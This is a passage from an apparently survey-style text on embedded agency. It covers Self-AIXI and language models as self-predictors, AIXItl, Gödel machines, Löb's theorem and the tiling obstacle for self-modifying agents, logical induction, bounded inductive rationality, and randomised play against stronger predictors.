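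The choice of language matters less for forecasts as evidence accumulates, because they converge to the truth under any of these priors. A defender of Meulemans and colleagues can reply with this point, but it doesn't help with actions the agent never tries, where the initial weights may permanently determine its behaviour. Bennett credits the framework with making mutual prediction coherent and suggests combining it with Stack Theory.

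### Language models as self-predictors

Catt and colleagues think Self-AIXI suits large language models because it turns planning into prediction, which these models do well. They add that a designer can examine Self-AIXI's model of itself separately from its model of the world, but that this benefit and the guarantees both disappear if the predictor is a black box instead of a Bayesian mixture. Meulemans and colleagues see a closer match with their own agents, since a language model acting as an agent uses one network to predict both its actions and its observations. Copies of one model are also an obvious case of functional similarity. Meulemans and colleagues note, however, that developers usually use the predictor only as a starting point and then train it on the rewards of past behaviour, instead of using it to predict how other agents will change. One can also leave out reward and treat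 a language model purely as a predictor. Its actions are then the beliefs that come true because it holds them, such as "I will send this message". This definition does not yet separate an action from its consequences, because "the message will arrive" can also come true because the model believes it.

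## How can an agent trust reasoning it has no time to carry out?

An agent can trust reasoning it has no time to carry out if it can prove that such reasoning gives good results, or if similar reasoning has a good record. Proofs give certainty, but they take a lot of computation to find, and an agent cannot prove in general that its own proofs are reliable, by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. Using a record takes less computation, but the known guarantees for agents that learn from records hold only in the long run.

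### AIXI*tl* and its proof requirement

AIXI*tl*, the computable version of AIXI, runs a large number of other programs instead of planning for itself. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward to expect, and AIXI*tl* takes the action with the highest estimate. A bad program could be chosen every time by outputting an enormous estimate. Hutter therefore admits a program only if there is a proof that, after every possible history, its estimate is at most the reward that AIXI's mixture would predict for it. One proof covers every estimate the program will ever output, so AIXI*tl* never has to check the reasoning behind a particular action.

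The designer chooses a maximum program length $l$, a maximum running time $t$ per step and a proof length $l_P$. AIXI*tl* then works as follows:

1. Before it acts at all, it generates every string of $l_P$ bits and keeps those that prove of some program that it never overstates.
2. It discards the programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. At each step, it runs every remaining program for time $t$. If a program has not finished by then, its stated reward counts as zero.
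4. It takes the action that comes with the highest stated reward.

Suppose one program outputs a reward estimate of 5 and would earn 6, while a second outputs 3 and would earn 9. AIXI*tl* follows the first because it cannot detect that the second underestimates its reward. A third program that would earn 20 is excluded if the proof that it never overestimates its reward is longer than $l_P$. The optimality theorem is consistent with this because it compares only estimates. No admissible program ever outputs a higher estimate than AIXI*tl* does. Hutter concedes that some programs may choose good actions quickly but need unreasonably long to justify them with a high estimate. AIXI*tl* can also switch programs at every step, so a program may have to continue a plan that another one began, which Hutter compares to taking over someone else's chess game in the middle.

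With $l = 100$, the agent has about $10^{30}$ programs to run at every step. The one-off preparation takes time of order $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$, which is about $10^{307}$ for proofs of only 1,000 bits. Hutter expects the preparation to take longer than all the steps in any reasonable lifetime combined, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

### The Gödel machine

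AIXI*tl* can never improve its own method of searching for proofs. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes an agent that can. It begins with an ordinary program for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial software, its utility function (including the cost of computing) and whatever its designers know about the environment. The search looks for a piece of new code together with a proof that

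$$u(\text{run the new code now}) > u(\text{do not run it now})$$

When it finds such a pair, the machine runs the new code, which may overwrite any of its software, including the proof search.

This condition is strict because if the machine doesn't run the new code now, it keeps searching and may find something better. Suppose a rewrite is worth 50, but continuing to search would lead to one worth 60, even after subtracting the value lost by waiting. The inequality is then false for the first rewrite. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the machine's axioms are consistent, any rewrite it adopts is globally optimal, meaning that adopting it is better than waiting for any alternative the search might produce.

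Proving the inequality doesn't require calculating either utility. For example, it may be easy to prove that the machine gains from a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes a moment to install. Schmidhuber also imagines a machine that starts out running AIXI*tl* in a world where pressing a lever always gives the maximum reward. A short proof shows that the machine should abandon AIXI*tl*'s enormous preparation and start pressing the lever.

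Finding proofs is harder in general. The initial search tries short programs that generate proofs, and gives shorter ones a larger share of the time. If the programs use ten possible instructions, one that is 20 instructions long gets a share of about $10^{-20}$. The machine may therefore take $10^{20}$ times as long to find a proof as it would if it knew which program to run. Schmidhuber proved that this search has the best possible order of complexity, but his theorem treats that factor as a constant. The machine can reduce the factor by rewriting the search, but first it has to find a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile.

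The Gödel machine must also ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much about such improvements either, but people often adopt software because it did well in tests. More recent programs inspired by the Gödel machine also rely on tests. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues study coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier systems built on whichever version scored highest on a programming benchmark, but Wang and colleagues find that a version's score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be, so they judge it by its descendants' performance instead. Their method resembles that of Hibbard's agent, which values an upgrade by what followed earlier ones, and it lacks the Gödel machine's certainty.

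### Löb's theorem

The Gödel machine cannot prove that its axioms are consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem of 1955 extends this result. Let $T$ be such a theory, and write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement that $T$ proves $\varphi$. Then

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

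The formula $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ means that if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true. Anyone who relies on $T$ believes this for every $\varphi$, but $T$ can prove the formula only for the $\varphi$ that it already proves.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, and add the negation of $\varphi$ to $T$ as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that $\varphi$ is false, and therefore that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$. But $T$ fails to prove $\varphi$ exactly when adding the negation of $\varphi$ to $T$ causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's result, which means that $T$ proves $\varphi$.

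### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for self-modifying agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They wanted an agent that acts only on proofs to be able to approve a successor that does the same. *Seeking Collaborators*, a project description from this line of research, defines a set of properties as tiling if an agent and a successor that both have them will avoid any self-modification that changes them.

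*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a simple model of the difficulty. An agent has a safe fallback action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component suggests other actions, each with a proof in theory $T$ that the action is at least as good as the fallback. The agent checks the proof, takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, and otherwise takes the fallback.

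Now the component suggests building a successor with the same design and the same theory $T$, but a better source of suggestions. To approve it, the agent has to prove that the successor will do at least as well as its fallback. The argument runs into trouble at the fourth step:

1. The agent doesn't know which action the successor will take, because that depends on observations and suggestions that do not exist yet.
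2. It can read the successor's program, so it can prove that the successor will either fall back or take an action that $T$ proves to be at least as good.
3. If the successor falls back, there is nothing more to prove.
4. If the successor takes some other action, the agent needs to prove: if $T$ proves that the action is at least as good as the fallback, then it is.
5. The agent needs this for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove it only if $T$ already proves that every possible action is at least as good as the fallback.

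The statement in the last step would mean that the fallback is the worst action, worse even than setting fire to the building. A trustworthy theory does not prove this, so the agent cannot approve the successor. It cannot even approve leaving its own program unchanged, since an unchanged agent is also a successor that uses $T$.

The agent could avoid the fourth step by working out and checking each of the successor's actions, but the successor is useful because it can find actions that the agent cannot. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge: an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart. They use the term "Vingean reflection" for reasoning reliably about such a successor. Their report, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises, says that the usual way of maximising expected utility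 ignores the principle. For example, the value recursion works out the best action after every possible history before it chooses the current one.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Gödel machine has the same problem, because it can't prove that a new version using the same theory will be reliable. It also has trouble with the value of not switching, which is the other side of its inequality. If its theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could prove anything, and might by luck adopt the best possible program. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that a rewrite is better than not switching. Schmidhuber's lever example avoids these problems because pressing the lever earns the maximum reward, which no other program could exceed, and requires no further proofs.

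### An agent that never presses the button

Giving an agent an axiom that its successors' proofs are reliable makes its theory inconsistent if the successors use the same theory. This follows from Gödel's result. Fallenstein and Soares use an example that doesn't depend on the details of logic to show how such trust can go wrong.

In the procrastination paradox, an agent wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it does nothing, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. Since the agent trusts such proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way, and does nothing. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed.

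An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't prove that its next version's proofs are reliable, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that this obstacle also protects the agent, and that a good solution to it must not bring the paradox back.

### Partial ways round the obstacle

The simplest solution is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be ordinary set theory, and let each $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus the axiom that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, which can approve one that uses $T_5$, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent has only $T_0$ and cannot approve another successor.

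Fallenstein found an infinite chain of theories in which each theory proves that the next is reliable, but only for statements of the form "for every time $\ell$, some checkable condition holds". One such condition is "up to time $\ell$, the agent has not destroyed the world". The statement that someone will eventually press the button does not have this form, so the agent cannot use a later version's proof of it to justify waiting.

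Many ordinary goals don't have this form either, but Fallenstein and Soares show how to convert a discounted sum of utilities into it. To prove that a new plan is at least as good as its fallback over an infinite future, the agent only needs to prove that, for every pair of times $T$ and $T'$, the plan's utility up to $T$, plus the most it could gain afterwards, is at least the fallback's utility up to $T'$. Each comparison involves only finite sums, so a program can check it if the utilities are computable.

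Another solution, model polymorphism, lets an agent rely on an exact copy of itself, though only for part of its goal. The agent proves safety for a number of steps that its theory leaves unspecified, and it accepts a copy's proofs for one step fewer. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI workshop, compares several of these designs. It calls the chain of theories above a "consistency waterfall", and an earlier chain in which each theory fully trusts the next "Marcello's waterfall".

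| Design | Can approve successors | Avoids endless delay | Can trust an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary set theory | No | Yes | No |
| Descending theories | A fixed number of times | Yes | No |
| Marcello's waterfall | Indefinitely | No | No |
| Consistency waterfall | Indefinitely | Yes | No |
| Model polymorphism | Indefinitely | Yes | For later decisions only |

An agent that can't trust an exact copy of itself has to rewrite itself whenever it examines its own program, because it prefers a successor with the next theory in the chain to staying as it is. It also can't trust its own notes. Suppose an agent proves a difficult theorem, writes it in a notebook because its memory is nearly full, and reads it a week later. It can infer that it once proved the theorem, but by Löb's theorem it can't infer from this alone that the theorem is true, so it has to prove it again. The mathematician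 Nik Weaver suggested letting the agent act on "I proved that this is safe" exactly as it would act on "this is safe". This solves the notebook problem but doesn't remove the original obstacle to trusting an exact copy.

It is less clear whether an agent facing a hard decision should adopt the choice it sees an exact copy of itself make in the same situation. Doing so would save a lot of computing, but none of the designs in the table allow it. A reader of the workshop's list argued that they are right not to, because someone could get such an agent to take any action by telling it that it was about to take that action. The agent would conclude that the action must be safe, and take it. The reply in the list was to allow an agent to adopt a choice only where the other agent worked out the answer for itself. That seems right, but the agent then needs evidence of how its copy reached the decision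 as well as what it decided.

Fallenstein and Soares do not expect real agents to base all their behaviour on proofs. They study proofs because logic is a natural tool for reasoning about programs, and because similar problems appear in other approaches. For example, an early attempt by Paul Christiano and colleagues to replace proofs with probabilities suffers from nearly the same procrastination paradox.

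Proofs about programs have also become more practical. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that progress in verification and language models makes it worth requiring a proof that each self-modification preserves certain properties of the system. This avoids the obstacle if the proof checker never changes, since the system then never has to prove that a new checker is reliable. However, the system also can't improve the checker's rules.

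### Hibbard's finite universe

Hibbard replies that the obstacle comes from infinite mathematics. Gödel's and Löb's theorems concern theories about all the natural numbers. In a finite universe, an agent needs only finite models, and every question about a finite model is decidable, because a program can check every case and stop with the right answer. In principle, an agent could therefore determine whether a successor is safe without trusting anyone's proofs.

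An agent short of computing time can't check every case. A device with only 300 bits of memory has $2^{300}$ possible states, or about $10^{90}$. A computer that checked $10^{18}$ of them per second would need about $10^{72}$ seconds, and the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old. The agent also has to do its checking from inside the universe it is checking.

Putting a limit on the length of proofs does weaken Gödel's result. A theory can prove that it contains no contradiction with a proof shorter than $n$ symbols, for any particular $n$. In the 1980s, however, the logician Pavel Pudlák showed that such a proof must itself be almost as long as $n$. An agent that can afford proofs of a million symbols therefore has little hope of vouching in this way for a successor that can search through proofs of a trillion. (Löb's theorem has a version for limited proofs too, which matters for programs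 that read each other.)

Hibbard's argument shows that no law of logic prevents an agent in a finite universe from knowing that its successor is safe, but it doesn't give the agent a way to find out before it has to decide. His own agent avoids the question because it never tries to prove anything about its successors.

### Logical induction

An agent that can't finish a proof may still have good reason to expect a particular result. Someone who has watched a program print a thousand even numbers will expect the next to be even, without running the program further or proving anything about it. Ordinary probability theory doesn't describe such expectations well, because it requires a perfectly coherent agent to be certain of every logical consequence of what it knows, including the program's next output.

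Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed an alternative in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their agent, a logical inductor, maintains a list of probabilities for logical statements and revises it every day. They treat these probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, defines three ingredients:

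- The market is a computable sequence of prices between 0 and 1 for every statement, one set of prices per day.
- The deductive process is a slow, reliable program that publishes a growing list of proven statements.
- A trader is a rule for buying and selling shares, which may take the prices into account. A trader is efficient if the time it needs on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

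A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are unlimited. An outcome is possible if it is consistent with what the deductive process has published so far, so a share in a sentence not yet proved or disproved could be worth nothing or a dollar. The market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

This requirement rules out many kinds of bad reasoning. If the market kept pricing both a statement and its negation at $0.40, a trader could buy one share in each for a total of $0.80 every day. One of the two must pay a dollar, so the trader would gain $0.20 each time without risk. If the price of a statement kept swinging between $0.30 and $0.60, a trader could profit forever by buying low and selling high. The prices must therefore converge, and their limits must form a consistent set of probabilities.

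The criterion also requires market prices to reflect patterns before the deductive process confirms them. Suppose a program always prints an even number, and the $n$th statement is that it does so on input $n$. The deductive process may take $2^n$ days to prove the $n$th statement. A trader that buys these shares whenever they are cheap, and limits how much it has at stake until earlier shares pay out, would make money indefinitely unless the price on day $n$ of the $n$th statement approached 1. Where no efficient trader can find a pattern, prices approach the right frequency instead, such as 0.1 for statements that some extremely remote digit of $\pi$ is a 7.

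To construct such a market, Garrabrant and colleagues gradually add traders from a list of all efficient traders. They give each trader a budget, combine the traders' orders, and look for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, as long as each trader's orders change continuously with the prices. Allowing random answers similarly ensures that a reflective oracle exists.

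### Beliefs about its own beliefs

A logical inductor's probabilities are the output of a program, so it can also assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. It learns to do this accurately, so that if it gives some statement a probability clearly above 0.6 today, it will also give a probability close to 1 to "today's probability of that statement is above 0.6", on all but the early days.

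The self-referring statement "today's price of this statement is below 0.3" shows why the word "clearly" is necessary. If the price were noticeably below 0.3, the statement would be true and traders would profit by buying it. If the price were noticeably above 0.3, the statement would be false and they would profit by selling it. The price therefore converges to 0.3, just as a reflective oracle has to answer the program Contrary with a particular probability. Whether the statement is true on a given day depends on a difference between the price and 0.3 that is too small for traders to exploit.

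The inductor also trusts its later beliefs. Write $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ for the price of $\varphi$ on day $n$, let $f(n)$ be some later day, and let $\mathbb{E}_n$ be the average that the market expects on day $n$. Roughly, as $n$ grows,

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi) \approx \mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{P}_n\big(\varphi \mid \mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

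The first formula means that the inductor doesn't expect to change its mind in any particular direction. The second means that if it supposes it will later give $\varphi$ a probability above 0.9, it now gives $\varphi$ a probability of at least about 0.9. It doesn't need to know what reasoning will produce the later probability.

A trader enforces the first of these. Suppose a share in $\varphi$ costs 0.5 today, and a contract that will pay the share's price next year sells for 0.7. The trader buys the share and sells the contract. Next year it sells the share and uses the proceeds to pay off the contract. It keeps the 0.2 difference, whatever the share's price is then.

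This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, which concerns exact trust and certainty. The inductor's trust is approximate, and it never becomes certain of anything that its theory can't prove. If the theory is arithmetic, for example, the probability it assigns to the consistency of arithmetic converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. But it becomes nearly certain that no contradiction has a proof of fewer than $g(n)$ symbols, for any computable function $g$, however fast it grows. An agent that relied on proofs would need, for each such conclusion, a proof whose length grows almost in proportion to $g(n)$. The inductor instead learns the conclusion from the fact that all bets on a contradiction have lost.

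The theorem applies more narrowly to an agent that can be damaged, because "later prices" are the numbers that the market's program produces when it runs correctly. The robot that misbehaves in radioactive rooms might be wrong to trust the beliefs it will actually have, even though it is right to trust the ones its program would produce if it ran correctly. A logical inductor also only forms beliefs, so a designer has to add a rule for choosing actions, which causes further problems when something predicts what the agent will do.

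### Good beliefs with no deadline

*Logical Induction* calls the inductor's beliefs timely because it can learn to believe theorems before the deductive process proves them. But the paper's theorems only describe what happens as the number of days $n$ grows without limit. One could replace the prices for the first million days with nonsense, and the market would still satisfy the logical induction criterion, since a trader can make only a limited profit in a million days.

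No program can calculate, for every statement, when its price will settle near its limit. Suppose one could find a day from which the price stays within 0.1 of the limit. The limit is 1 if the statement is provable and 0 if its negation is provable, so looking up the price on that day would distinguish provable statements from those with provable negations. Logicians have proved that no program can do this for a theory that includes basic arithmetic.

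The construction is also very slow, because each day it has to find prices that defeat a growing collection of traders in every possible combination of outcomes. An agent with limited time would have to approximate it, and the theorems about trust would not automatically apply to the approximation.

### Testing hypotheses that promise rewards

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer apply a similar idea directly to decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces a new set of options in every round. It chooses one, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers hypotheses, which are efficient programs that recommend an option in each round and promise a certain reward for it. Two conditions make the agent rational in their sense:

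- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it infinitely often by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take 0.6 for certain or bet on the result of a computation that it has no time to run. The bet pays 1 if the result is even and 0 otherwise. One hypothesis always recommends the bet and predicts a reward of 1. If the results are even half the time, the reward falls short of the prediction by 0.5 per test on average. The total shortfall is about 10 after 20 tests and keeps growing, so the agent is allowed to keep taking the 0.6. If the results are always even, there is never a shortfall, and the agent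 can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. After the last rejection, its estimate must be at least 1. Since its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, it must take the bet nearly always, as it would if it had run the computation.

Testing need not lower the agent's average reward much. If the agent tests a hypothesis in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it makes only 20 tests in the first million rounds. In the long run, the agent therefore does at least as well on average as any efficient hypothesis whose promises hold. It also learns to value a lottery at its expected reward if no efficient hypothesis can predict the outcome.

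Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it predicts, up to its balance. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that bids too much loses money. The agent also gives hypotheses small regular allowances, so even a bankrupt one can eventually bid again. No account can go below zero, so the total by which the agent overestimates its rewards can't exceed the total allowances. If total allowances grow more slowly than the number of rounds, the average overestimate per round is at most zero in the limit.

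This takes much less computation than finding prices for a logical inductor. The agent only has to run its hypotheses and compare their bids, and it can start with a few and add others slowly. But like the inductor, it has no deadline for learning, because a hypothesis may have to wait a very long time for its next test. The theory also judges each choice by the reward in the same round. A choice such as installing a successor affects every later round and may be impossible to undo, so the agent can't test it repeatedly.

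### Approximate trust in a successor

Probabilities have also changed the study of tiling. In 2025, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that maximises expected utility sees no advantage in modifying itself. One assumption is that the agent knows its later self will choose the best available action. This requires logical omniscience, because identifying the best action may take a computation that the agent has no time for.

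*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens that assumption. If the agent's expectation about its later choice is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, then no self-modification looks more than $\varepsilon$ better than staying the same. For example, an agent that underestimates the value of its later choice by 0.01 could be tempted only by modifications that seem to gain it at most 0.01.

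However, the theorem does not make the error small. The agent has to learn to predict its later choices, and its error must shrink simultaneously for all the modifications it might consider, including ones it has never tried. The agent that quits every morning shows how hard this can be. A logical inductor's trust in its later beliefs is a natural starting point, but there is no bound on how long that trust takes to develop, and it doesn't extend to other inductors. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a description of a current research project, addresses the second limitation. It proposes modelling human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and studying when the first should trust the second.

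## What should an agent do when a stronger agent can predict it?

An agent that a stronger agent can predict should usually choose at random, using random numbers that the predictor cannot see. The right probabilities depend on the game, and the learning rules theorists have studied do not always find them. In some games, however, an agent does better by being predictable than by randomising.

### Why the predicted player loses

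The prospecting machine lost every round of matching pennies because its opponent could run the machine's rule on the same record. In this game, one player, the predictor, wins if the coins match, and the other, the evader, wins if they differ. A more complicated deterministic rule would not help the evader, because the predictor could still run it and would only have to compute for longer.

Tossing a fair coin protects the evader against an opponent that can predict it, but the evader then wins only half the rounds on average, even against an opponent that always lays heads. A deterministic evader could beat that opponent every time. Whether the evader should toss the coin therefore depends on which player can predict the other.

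### An arms race in computing power

Hibbard studied this contest in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008), building on a result of Shane Legg about sequences that don't depend on the predictor. No program can learn to predict every sequence that a computer can generate. But Legg showed that for any limit on computing time, some program can learn to predict every sequence that a computer can generate within that limit. This holds even if the limit doubles with every symbol.

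Hibbard proved the same for evaders that watch the predictor's moves and respond to them. Let $f(n)$ be the time limit for move $n$. To predict move $n+1$, the predictor

1. runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $f(n+1)$ steps, with its own past moves as their input,
2. discards the programs that fail to reproduce the evader's moves so far, and
3. lays the side that the first remaining program, in a fixed order, would lay next.

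A wrong program can make the predictor lose at most one round, because the program then no longer fits the record. Once the predictor has eliminated the wrong programs that come before the evader's own, it wins every round.

An evader can use the same method and choose the opposite side, so it eventually beats every predictor that keeps within the limit. The two results are consistent because each method takes longer than the limit it sets for its opponent. After 100 rounds, the predictor has about $10^{30}$ programs to run for each move. If the limit is $2^n$ steps, then after 400 rounds, running just one program in full would take more operations than the universe has performed in its history, which the physicist Seth Lloyd estimates at no more than $10^{120}$. The theorem shows that an agent with a large enough advantage in computing power always wins, but no real agent could have the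 advantage it describes.

Hibbard therefore ran experiments with much weaker players. Each player keeps a table of how often recent sequences of moves have occurred and uses it to guess the other player's next move. The winner of each round takes space from the loser's table. In the default settings of the code, which Hibbard later reprinted, a full table has 1,364 entries and each player starts with about a fifth of that. The winner takes eight entries per round, and the tables grow by up to 1% every 100 rounds. Each player makes a random move about once in 100 rounds.

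Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually got all the space and kept it. More frequent random moves prevented this, because they let the loser win some rounds and come back. Tables that grew fast enough also prevented it.

This outcome depends on how a beaten player behaves. In the code, a player that finds nothing relevant in its table always plays the same side, which an opponent with a working table soon learns to predict. According to a comment in the code, a random move at that point would let the loser back into the game. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a weak player can lose everything if it rarely randomises, but they don't show that it has to lose. Hibbard suggests that the same race takes place in financial markets, war and politics, and may help to explain growing inequality, but the experiments don't test this.

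A moderate computational advantage may help very little against an opponent that randomises. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1993) models players as machines with a fixed number of internal states. Suppose one machine has the square or the cube of the other's number of states, and they play a repeated zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. As both machines grow, the average payoff still approaches what it would be if neither could predict the other, because the weaker player can choose its machine at random and the stronger one then has to work out which machine it is facing. In matching pennies, a machine needs about $2^n$ states to beat every $n$-state machine in all but finitely many rounds, which is about $10^{15}$ states for $n = 50$.

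### How many coin tosses the weaker player needs

The predictor's list of programs includes those that generate random-looking moves from a fixed starting number, or seed. In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2011) calculated that a player needs $n$ truly random tosses to be sure of breaking even over $n$ rounds. If it has fewer, an opponent that knows its program can list every sequence of moves the tosses could produce, strike out those that don't fit the record so far, and bet on the most common next move among the remaining sequences.

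If the weaker player has only 90 coin tosses for 100 rounds, it will lose at least 55 rounds on average. It can limit its average losses to 55 by tossing a coin in each of the first 90 rounds. It then loses about 45 of those rounds and all of the last ten.

The opponent's method is impractical because it has to keep track of $2^{90}$ possible sequences. Budinich and Fortnow show that far fewer tosses are enough if both players' computing time can grow only as a fixed power of the number of rounds. The player uses a short random seed to generate a long sequence that no such opponent can distinguish from real coin tosses. In a long enough game of $n$ rounds, a seed of $\sqrt{n}$ tosses is enough, which would be a thousand tosses for a million rounds. This requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography assumes that such functions exist.

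Hibbard correctly warns that an opponent with enough computing power will defeat pseudo-random play. But if the seed is secret and one-way functions exist, the computing power needed grows faster than any fixed power of the game's length.

Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, showed that the need for fresh randomness in every round also applies to all two-player zero-sum games that require random play. They also found games that need only a fixed number of coin tosses, however many rounds there are. In these games, each player has some equilibrium that gives it a higher payoff than the minimum the others could force on it. Players can therefore be predictable in most rounds, because the others would punish any player who exploited this and leave it worse off.

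### An environment that rewrites the agent's memory

A predictor needs hardly any computing power if it controls what the agent remembers. In an example from Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, the environment can overwrite the agent's entire memory after each step. It writes the same memory after the first and second steps and records which action the agent takes at the second step. From then on, whenever the agent takes that action, the environment gives it a reward of 0 and writes the same memory again. Any other action earns a reward of 1.

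A deterministic agent chooses its action from its memory alone, so it repeats its second action forever and always gets a reward of 0, however intelligent it is. Orseau and Ring give the average reward of an agent that chooses evenly at random as $1/|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. This is correct for two actions. With more actions, a random agent in the environment they describe gets a higher average reward of $1 - 1/|A|$, because it repeats the bad action only once in $|A|$ steps.

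The agent loses because the environment can access all of its memory. Even a deterministic agent could vary its actions if it had a protected counter of the steps so far. Hibbard thinks it is more realistic for an agent to have a small secure memory, where it could keep cryptographic keys to check whether anything has altered the rest of its memory.

Unpredictable behaviour also makes an agent's memory harder to forge. An agent can recognise a history as false if it contains an action that the agent would not have taken, so a forger has to predict the agent. Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that in some environments an agent seeking reward settles into behaviour that a program can predict. The environment could then keep altering the agent's history forever without being detected. They argue that an agent seeking knowledge would never become predictable in this way, so it could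 miss only finitely many alterations.

### Hibbard's stochastic action

Hibbard's agent can learn from experience when to randomise. In the book's version of the design, it has one extra action, the stochastic action, which makes it pick one of its ordinary actions at random and carry it out. The environment receives only the ordinary action, with no sign that the agent picked it at random.

The agent flags each random choice in its own record. It removes the flags before fitting its model of the environment, since the environment can't respond to what it can't observe. For its model of its own values, it keeps the flags but hides which action it drew at random. It therefore learns one value for deliberately laying heads, one for deliberately laying tails and one for choosing at random.

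Suppose a win at matching pennies is worth 1 and only the present round counts. Against a strong predictor, the agent learns that either deliberate move is worth about 0 and a fair random choice about 0.5, so it randomises. Against an opponent it can predict, a deliberate move is worth close to 1, so it stops randomising. It doesn't have to work out who its opponent is or how the opponent makes its predictions.

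The agent also needs probabilities for the random choice. If $\rho(r \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ will turn out to have value $r$, Hibbard weights each possible value by its size:

$$p(r \mid a) = \frac{r\,\rho(r \mid a)}{\sum_{r'} r'\,\rho(r' \mid a)}$$

The agent draws one value for each action from these weighted probabilities and takes the action with the highest draw. If several actions tie, it picks one of them at random. (In the full rule, the agent does this separately for each hidden state that its model considers possible, and averages the results.)

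The weighting is meant to favor actions that usually fail but sometimes have a very high value. Suppose one action has value 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, while another always has value 0.1. The first is worth three times as much on average, but with unweighted draws the agent would choose the second 70% of the time. Weighting removes the zeros, so the draw for the first action is always 1 and the agent always chooses it.

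### Testing the rule on an uneven game

The same weighting causes trouble in an uneven version of matching pennies. Suppose the agent now wins by matching, and scores 0.9 for a match on heads and 0.3 for a match on tails. The predictor knows the agent's probabilities but not the result of its random choice, and it chooses the side that gives the agent the lower expected score. The example covers a single round and ignores any later effects.

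| Agent's probability of heads | Average if predictor lays heads | Average if predictor lays tails | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The safest mix is 25% heads. It favours the less valuable side, because a predictor that expected heads more often would always lay tails.

Hibbard's rule puts all the probability on heads. Playing heads leads to 0.9 or 0, but the weighting removes the 0, so heads scores 0.9 as long as the model gives it any chance of winning, however small. Tails always scores 0.3 for the same reason. The predictor therefore plays tails, and the agent gets nothing. The agent can learn that its stochastic action has become worthless, but it has no other way to randomise.

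In the ordinary game, both sides get the same value, so the tie-break chooses each with equal probability. This is the right answer, but the agent reaches it only because the two payoffs are equal. If one side had a slightly higher payoff, and rounding didn't remove the difference, the agent would always choose that side.

The agent's values normally include later utilities too, which would spread out the possible values on both sides, so the rule would probably give each side some chance. But nothing in the rule moves the agent towards 25%, because the rule doesn't account for how the predictor would respond to a different mix.

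The agent could do better by learning a separate value for each of several biased coins. Against this predictor, it would find that the coin with 25% heads earned the most. Hibbard suggests that the special rule may be unnecessary, because an agent might work out that it should find a source of random numbers, act on them and keep them secret. It could then use the numbers to simulate a coin with any bias.

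### Learning when rewards depend on the policy

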